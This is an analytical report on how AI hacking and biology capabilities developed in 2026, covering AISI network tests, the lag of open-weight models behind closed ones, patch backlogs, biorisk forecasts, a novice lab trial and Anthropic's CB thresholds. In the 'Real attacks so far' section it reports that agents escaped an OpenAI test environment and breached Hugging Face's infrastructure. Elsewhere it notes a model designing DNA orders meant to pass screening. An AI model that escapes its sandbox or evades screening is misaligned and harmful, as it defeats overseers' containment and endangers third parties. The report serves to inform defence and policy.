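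AISI's simulated networks test something closer to a real attack. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model must get through 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, 6 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent.

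In both simulations the attacker starts with a foothold inside, nobody is watching the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. If defenders had a one-in-twenty chance of catching the intruder at each step of a 32-step attack, only about a fifth of the attacks that now succeed would reach the end. The results are good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but weak evidence about its chances against a company with a competent security team.

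### The lag between closed and open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 of the self-contained problems, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put open models' lag behind closed ones at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for the open models of January to September 2025.

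DeepSeek's model did much worse on the network than on the short problems, where it had seemed nearly as good as GLM-5.2. On the network it fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best at hacking when it was released. A single figure for the lag therefore leaves out differences between tasks, and the lag may be longer for the sustained attacks that matter most.

The doubling time converts a lag in months into a difference in ability. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is m months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

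2^(m / 4.7).

With a lag of 4 months, closed models could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open models could, and with a lag of 7 months, about 2.8 times as long. On the same trend, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months corresponds to a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, so the gap in ability had narrowed along with the gap in time.

This conversion assumes that all models stay on the trend, but Mythos Preview had just risen above it. If its horizon was four times what the trend predicted and open models kept improving at the old rate, they would need two extra doublings to catch up. That would add 9.4 months to the usual lag, so the window would last 13 to 16 months instead of 4 to 7. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

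The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and more attempts would not necessarily have got it to step 32. The low price matters more for easy targets. On problems that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost 28 cents each and Opus cost $12.50. DeepSeek's price would appeal to a criminal who wants to try thousands of badly protected organisations.

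### The countdown from 7 April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months from that date, the preparation window would end between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Other estimates were longer, such as Fox's one to two years, which would have put the end between April 2027 and April 2028.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI, another American developer, was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of tests, although evidence in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's model was further ahead in building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. A second closed model did not end the preparation window, but keeping it open no longer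 depended on one company's decision.

Open models at first seemed to be falling behind, much as AISI had warned they might. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models succeeded on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

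Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It released the weights at the end of August, after its two-week delay and about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview through the same two exploit-building tests, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploit for a known Chrome flaw | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
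| Full takeover of an open-source program, 100 tasks | 4 per cent | 6 per cent |

Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test, so open models went from no successes with GLM-5.2 to about the level of Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3 in roughly ten weeks. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview still failed about seven times out of eight on the first test, but a failed attempt does little harm to an attacker who is working on a copy of the software on their own machine.

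Z.ai caught up so quickly partly because it trained its model specifically for hacking, by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios reported. It also knew from Anthropic's announcement that such a capability was possible, much as Soviet scientists knew that an atomic bomb could work. A lag measured across models that developers had not trained specifically for hacking may overestimate how long it takes to catch up once a developer makes hacking a goal.

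GLM-5.3 did not match the closed models at everything. According to the business news site KrASIA, Z.ai conceded that the model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them deeply or running a whole operation. In the company's own figures, published by eWeek, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, at finding flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4 against 78.0). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. AsiaOne also reports that NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

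Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. This could inflate its score on any test built from public flaws, including ExploitBench, because the model may have seen parts of the answer in training. Memorized code would help less with a flaw nobody has written about.

Nathan Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by Interconnects, had described open models as keeping pace on prominent tests but lacking the reliability of closed models when working as agents in varied situations. By the autumn, this was less true of network attacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Claude Mythos 5, the June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The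 table gives the number of complete attacks, as reported in Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus on every machine, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Patched machines and restricted accounts, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No known weakness after a security review | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

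The comparison with Mythos Preview is indirect, because it attacked different networks in the spring. But Epoch AI notes that Mythos 5 was a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests, so an open model that equals Mythos 5 at network attacks is probably at least close to Mythos Preview. Each successful run with Kimi cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, a success rate of three in ten means each completed attack costs about $140.

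AISI did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro builds exploits. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This is a sensible precaution, but its value is limited when GLM-5.3 is also available. An attacker can use GLM-5.3 to build the exploit and Kimi to move through the network, or can try to restore Kimi's ability with further training.

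An open model came close to Mythos Preview in building exploits after 143 days, and in attacking networks after about seven months. Both dates fit the simple extrapolation from the lag, which AISI now says has "broadly held". AISI's earlier warning of a break from this pattern was reasonable at the time, and Kimi K3's results in the same month seemed to support it. The evidence covers only one jump in capability and two developers, so seven months is not a guaranteed minimum or maximum for planning.

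The window was probably shorter for some adversaries. A government with its own AI laboratories, or with spies in someone else's, may have a capability before anyone releases an open-weight model that has it, and would not announce it. Seven months is therefore a better estimate for a criminal gang than for a major power.

AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra models have already broken into the third network in the table, the one with no known weakness, in every run they completed. Within a year or so, a downloadable model may therefore be able to break into a network that Kimi could not enter in December. If a defence takes much longer to build than open models take to catch up, it will face later models by the time it is finished. Suppose an organisation spends two years building protection against today's best closed model. If open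 models reach that level after six months and keep improving at the old rate for another 18 months, they will then handle tasks about 14 times as long as that model can today.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

A defender who finds a flaw must confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainer, who must write a patch, or repair to the code. Every user must then install the patch. The industry's custom is to keep a flaw secret for 90 days after discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to update. A flaw found on 7 April and patched on the last permitted day would stay secret for about 135 days, until 20 August. GLM-5.3's weights came out little more than a week later. For any flaw found after the middle of April, defenders could follow the custom exactly and still have many unpatched machines when attackers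 got a comparable tool.

Project Glasswing shows how far the work got in practice. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. In May, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the search had found 23,019 suspected flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) noted that the company's public dashboard then listed 1,596 flaws reported to the maintainers of 281 projects, and 97 flaws with patches. In September, Garrity (2026) reviewed the records again for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

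| | 22 May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |

In September, five months after the announcement and with GLM-5.3 already public, fewer than one in sixty suspected flaws had a patch. Excluding reports that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, about 1,900 known flaws still needed a patch. Patches had arrived at a little over 90 a month since May. At that rate, clearing the existing reports would take about 20 months, even if Anthropic sent no more.

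Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average was calculated six weeks into the project, so it could include only flaws that were repaired quickly. It also leaves out the time a report waits before a maintainer starts work on it. If a volunteer needs two weeks for each repair and receives ten reports at once, the last flaw will be patched after 20 weeks. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they already had too little time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

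The figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is. In May most reports were still well within their 90 days, and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. Many findings are also less dangerous than the model's ratings suggested. Outside experts and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, and confirmed 90.6 per cent as real but only 62.4 per cent as serious. Garrity found a wider difference in the later records. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two severity categories, and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there.

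Anthropic's counts of patched flaws are inconsistent. Its dashboard gives 421, while its detailed list marks only 202 as fixed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* had earlier said that something in the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details. If the lower number is right, the backlog is larger and repairs are slower than the dashboard suggests, which weakens the case that defenders were ready.

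A flaw that only Anthropic knows about does no harm unless somebody else finds it, which is another reason not to treat the whole backlog as dangerous. Others do find some of the same flaws, since maintainers had already patched 18 of those on the list before Anthropic reported them. As more people get models of this quality, two of them are presumably more likely to find the same flaw, and not all of them will report it.

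Large companies that control their own code did much better. Firefox's developers fixed hundreds of flaws in a single month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Customers of a new Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed to companies fixing their own software, without having to ask volunteers to do it. An online service that can find a flaw, fix it and install the repair within a month has ample time in a window of nearly five months.

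Expanding Glasswing helps only some of the organisations initially outside it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. These organisations can search their own systems, but small hospitals and water companies mostly buy their software and have to wait for the supplier's patch.

Industrial equipment can have a far longer lead time, because an operator may have to stop production to update it. Suppose a plant installs patches only during an annual shutdown. If the supplier takes three months to write a patch and it arrives just after the plant restarts, the plant must wait another year to install it, so protection takes about 15 months. Given the window of nearly five months after Mythos Preview, the margin is about −10 months. The plant could improve the margin by isolating its control systems from the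 internet, which does not require a patch.

### Whether defenders gain as much speed as attackers

Several Glasswing partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. An attacker with the same model gets the same benefit and can also use it to build the exploit. After finding a flaw, a defender has more left to do than an attacker, and much of that work involves people who do not have the model.

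In an illustrative case, an attacker without AI needs 60 days to find a flaw and 30 to turn it into an attack. A defender needs 60 days to find the flaw, 30 to check and patch it, and 90 to get the patch onto users' machines. If AI makes finding flaws and building exploits ten times faster, the attacker's time falls from 90 days to 9, and the defender's from 180 to 126. Even if AI cut the time for finding, checking and patching to zero, the defender would still need 90 days to distribute the patch.

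| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 90 days | 9 days |
| Defender, AI speeds up finding only | 180 days | 126 days |
| Defender, finding and patching take no time | 180 days | 90 days |

AI would also have to speed up patch installation for attackers and defenders to gain equally. Defenders have made some progress. Oracle says it fixes flaws several times faster than before, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But more patches give customers more to test and install. Delay after a patch is published has also become more dangerous, because Ament and colleagues have shown that AI can turn public fixes into exploits.

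Defenders have some advantages that the example leaves out. They can use a model to check new code for flaws before releasing it, and if they remove a flaw at that stage, nobody has to write or install a patch for it. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer in the long run. Owners of existing systems can require a second proof of identity at login, change insecure default settings and keep good logs without waiting for a supplier.

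The simulated networks give some idea of how much such measures help. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model that AISI tested in December, completed 3 of 10 attacks on the network with basic protection, 1 of 10 on the one with patched machines and restricted accounts, and none of 12 on the one with no known weakness. The networks differ in other ways, including where the attacker starts, and there were too few attempts to measure the effect of any single precaution. Still, the model did worse against better-protected networks, as a security engineer would expect, and antivirus by itself was not much of an obstacle.

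Based on the evidence from 2026, AI shortened preparation time more for attackers than for defenders when the software was already in use. The difference is greatest when one organisation finds the flaw, another fixes it and thousands more must install the fix.

### Real attacks so far

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert observed on 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. If the window closed at the end of August, one might expect more successful attacks soon afterwards. Lambert took the lack of attributed attacks as a reason not to ban open models.

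The lack of attributed attacks is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but five or six weeks is a short time. Criminals who break into a company often stay hidden until they have copied its data or prepared a ransom demand. Attribution is also harder with an open model. When somebody misuses a closed model, the developer has a record of the requests and can publish what it finds, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. When somebody runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, Z.ai has no such record, and investigators see only the break-in. There would therefore probably be no attributed attacks yet even if attackers were using the model.

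Meserole testified in June that groups linked to four governments were using AI agents at several stages of their attacks, so adversaries had begun to adopt the technology before GLM-5.3 existed. The testimony does not show how many of those attacks would have failed without AI. Planners would most want a count of the break-ins that AI made possible, separate from those it only made easier, but nobody has published one.

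The clearest case of an AI system breaking into a real company happened in the summer, during an OpenAI evaluation. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the agents escaped from the test environment, ExploitGym, and breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident weakens the objection that AI systems can do this only in simulations without defenders. But the agents came from a leading closed developer, so we can infer little from it about what a gang could have done with an open model at the time.

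On the defenders' side, Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank taking part in Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank could use the model's help at once because it did not have to find a flaw, wait for a supplier or install anything on other people's machines.

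## Whether biological test results signal real danger, and who foresaw them

Researchers can test an AI model's hacking ability on a simulated network, but they cannot directly test whether it could help someone start an epidemic. They rely instead on indirect evidence: written tests of laboratory knowledge, trials in which beginners handle a virus that causes no known disease, expert reviews and forecasts. In 2025, the written tests and the laboratory trials gave conflicting evidence. By April, OpenAI's model o3 had matched a group of leading virologists on a written test. That summer, novices who could use o3 and its competitors completed a set of virus-making tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

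### The forecast risk of an epidemic

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that public chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack above what the internet already allowed. It also pointed out that researchers had no detailed account of how better information leads to more harm, since an attacker must still make and release a biological agent.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. The participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had gained various abilities by early 2026. If AI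 could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent.

If the annual risk r stays the same, the risk over five years is

1 − (1 − r)⁵.

Over five years, an annual chance of 0.3 per cent becomes about 1.5 per cent, or one in 67, and an annual chance of 1.5 per cent becomes about 7.3 per cent, or one in 14.

The full virology test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, 172 of which need images. Experts average about 22 per cent on it. Most of the institute's participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, but when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio checked, o3 had already done so.

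The risk has not necessarily been 1.5 per cent since April 2025, because the experts were treating the test as a sign of wider ability. Someone who expected AI to pass it only in the 2030s probably pictured a model that would be good at much else by then. If the test was easier for AI than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence of that wider ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

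A later panel's answer fits this reading. After August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, the institute asked 77 people about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because the panel was different and its question slightly broader. But if all 77 had accepted the earlier experts' reasoning and known about o3's result, the median should have been closer to 1.5 per cent.

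Individual answers varied far more than the medians. A quarter of the later panel gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold range. There have been too few human-caused epidemics to show who is right. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is more informative than either number because the same experts gave both, so an expert who is generally too gloomy will have been too gloomy both times.

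Such figures can help a government decide whether a fairly cheap defence is worth buying. An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the experts were ten times too pessimistic, it would still mean at least 120. The figures are a poor basis for choosing a date, since most of the same experts were wrong by about five years or more in predicting when AI would match the virologists.

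### What novices did in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant work, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, with goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

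Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help more with the individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

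So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

The participants' records suggest why a model that does well on a virology test might help a beginner so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a virologist might notice but a beginner would not. Most questions on the full virology test include an image, but 40 per cent of the AI group never gave the models an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

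Better advice also helps only to the extent that bad advice was the obstacle. Suppose a novice already has an 80 per cent chance of finding the right instructions online. A perfect adviser raises that to 100 per cent, but the novice still has to do the work by hand, so overall success becomes at most 1.25 times as likely.

The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, as an attacker would. But they also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Five beginners with only the internet finished all three tasks, which is also a little worrying.

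The trial's largest limitation is the age of the models it tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate and note that models built specially for biology have appeared since. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Similar delays are normal in medicine, where the median randomised trial of a language model tested a model released 21 months earlier, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026).

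Hong and colleagues were quicker, publishing about ten months after o3 matched the virologists. But in hacking, open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months. If the lag in biology is similar, a government that waits for a trial to prove that a closed model helps novices will get that proof after anyone can download an equivalent open-weight model.

### Errors in opposite directions

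Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the trial's result before it was published, and report them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The predictions came from the later panel of 77, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The first row of the table comes from the earlier panel.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
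|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the top team on the virology test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| How many novices will finish the core tasks with the internet alone? | 12 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| How many will finish with the internet and AI? | 27 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but large enough to show that the last forecast was wrong. If 27 per cent of novices with AI could finish, about 21 of the 77 should have.

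The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8 per cent without AI and 16 per cent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years can forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups could be partly chance.

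Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Such a small change is defensible even after such a large error, because the question covered accidental leaks as well as attacks, and an accident at a professional laboratory does not depend on whether AI can teach a beginner to grow cells. The forecasters were also asked about 2028, when the models will be three years newer.

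The forecasters expected slow progress. They predicted that 7 per cent of novices using AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions deserve some caution, because the forecasters' previous guess had just proved too high, and the earlier panel's forecast for the written test had proved too cautious.

A government therefore needs separate dates for when AI passes the test, when it gives novices practical help, and when someone could have a usable weapon. AI had passed the test by April 2025, but the trial found no sign that it was substantially helping novices by August 2025. A weapon would come later still, because somebody must also obtain materials, carry out the whole process and spread the result. Planners who use the test date for all three will think every defence is already late, but if they dismiss the test because of the trial,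 they will have no warning until novices start to succeed.

### From a trial result to a risk estimate

Governments want to know how many epidemics to expect, but they cannot read that number directly from a test score or a success rate. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a way to convert these results into that number, using past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Righetti was also a senior author of the novice trial.

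Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of people with a science or engineering degree who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and enables them to design worrying attack plans. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Righetti estimates the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

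A simplified version shows how such a calculation works. Let A be the number of graduates who seriously try to cause an epidemic each year, c the share of them with the necessary skill, and s the chance that a skilled attacker succeeds. Then

annual risk ≈ A × c × s.

If one person tries each year, s is 8.5 per cent, and AI raises c from 2 to 12 per cent, then the risk rises from 0.17 to 1.02 per cent. These inputs are invented, and were chosen to give results close to Righetti's totals. A laboratory trial can improve only the estimate of c. If someone tries once in ten years instead of every year, both risks are ten times smaller, but no test of an AI model would show how often people try.

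The novice trial can be compared with Righetti's 10-point condition if its simpler tasks are accepted as a stand-in for making influenza. In the main result, the AI group did 1.4 points worse than the other group, but the range around that result extends to a gain of about 11 points. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis put the effect on the core tasks at about 1.3 times, which would be a gain of roughly 2 points. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell well short of Righetti's condition, but the trial does not quite rule out that they met it.

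The forecasting panels saw a weaker link between skill and risk than Righetti did. Parry and colleagues asked what would follow if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median estimate of epidemic risk was 0.7 per cent, about double the earlier figure, for a gain in skill twice as large as Righetti's. In the first study, experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The results differ partly because Righetti also assumes help with planning the attack. Eleven reviewers reached medians similar to Righetti's, but all their forecasts were highly uncertain. In all the estimates, the risk could reach about 1 per cent a year, but they differ in how much AI would have to improve first.

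### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI developers have to decide on each new model without waiting for a trial. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

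Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had not reached CB-2 either.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it applies the matching safeguards as a precaution. The classification is therefore compatible with the novice trial, since it shows only that Anthropic can no longer rule the danger out, not that beginners can now make weapons.

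The virology test no longer helps much with this decision, because every recent model passes and their order depends on which version of the test Anthropic uses. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent, more than twice the expert average. Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 on the current version, 59 per cent to 55, but lower on the previous one, 56 to 59.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies mainly on expert judgement. Its reviewers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise did not notice. The last weakness resembles the trouble novices had in the laboratory.

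Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a test in which teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with Mythos 5.2's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved time without turning the teams' ideas into workable plans.

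Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants to know what score would have changed it. He doubts that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. That is a serious problem if a government hopes to use the threshold as a warning, because the warning might come only once the capability exists.

The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence for it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them in chemistry. Two of those three rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero. Replacing one member of such a small panel could change the result. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities, although it had commissioned outside work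 on other risks.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the CB-2 threshold used to cover help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic changed it in 2026 to cover the replacement of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. In June, Anthropic described its decision on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have met the threshold under the old wording. A state that plans to respond when a developer announces CB-2 therefore depends on a definition the developer can change.

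Anthropic restricted some biology research on its general models while still judging them to be below the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit, with published warning levels that depend on which obstacles a model has reduced. These levels would be more useful to planners than a single threshold, because each obstacle suggests a different defence.

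Some evidence comes from real users, who were scientists rather than beginners. In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the company blocked them. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so the cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. But a trained scientist can spot a model's mistakes, so the novice trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps scientists.

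### Vaccines, DNA screening and stockpiles

Biological defences generally take longer than software repairs. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that a few weeks' head start may have been enough for companies that could repair their own software with Mythos, but that vaccines, equipment stockpiles and resilient infrastructure all have long lead times. Volunteer software projects also took much longer than a few weeks to repair their flaws, but a finished patch can be copied without limit, while factories have to make each mask and vaccine dose.

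The defences also differ in how much of the work can be done in advance.

| Defence | What takes the time | Can it be ready before anyone knows the pathogen? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Passing rules and getting every supplier to follow them | Mostly |
| Protective equipment | Budgets, manufacturing and storage | Yes |
| Vaccines | Development, trials and manufacturing | Only in part |

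Vaccines are the slowest defense in the way that matters most, because part of the work of developing them begins after the attack. Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally fast, reached the public about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. A government can prepare factories and trial plans beforehand, but until a vaccine is ready it needs another way to limit the spread, such as stockpiled masks.

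Screening is different because it can stop an attack before the pathogen is made. Companies that make synthetic DNA check who is ordering and what the order could be used to build. The delays in introducing screening are mostly legal and commercial, so a determined government could probably introduce it sooner than it could build a stockpile. But screening protects little if an attacker can find one supplier who does not check. Gounder identifies gaps in current screening and in American federal rules.

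AI might also help people evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic tests whether its models can design orders that would pass screening and still work, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. The company increasingly doubts that this test shows whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop it. The result is therefore a reason to keep improving the screening software, but not evidence that AI has defeated it.

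The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added danger. They put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers, their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, close to the original 0.3. Over five years, the risk would be about 6.1 per cent without these measures and 2.0 per cent with them.

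That forecast depends on safeguards that may not last, which included keeping the weights of frontier models closed and making the models resist attempts to get round their refusals. Developers can adjust a closed model's filters after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 per cent, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, but still barred fields such as virology. Developers cannot adjust filters this way on a model that people have already downloaded. If an open-weight model gains the same ability, much more of the protection will have to come from screening, and the institute does not state in its summary how far screening alone would reduce the risk.

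The gap between AI passing a test and giving practical help can give governments time to build slow defences. Suppose a closed model first gives novices substantial help in April 2028, and an equivalent open-weight model follows seven months later. If a screening law takes 18 months to put into effect and a stockpile takes 36, governments that start both in April 2028 will finish the law 11 months after the open-weight model arrives and the stockpile 29 months after. Had they started in April 2025, when AI matched the virologists, they would have finished the law 25 months before the model arrived and the stockpile 7 months before.

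## Whether governments have moved their deadlines, and whether AI was the reason

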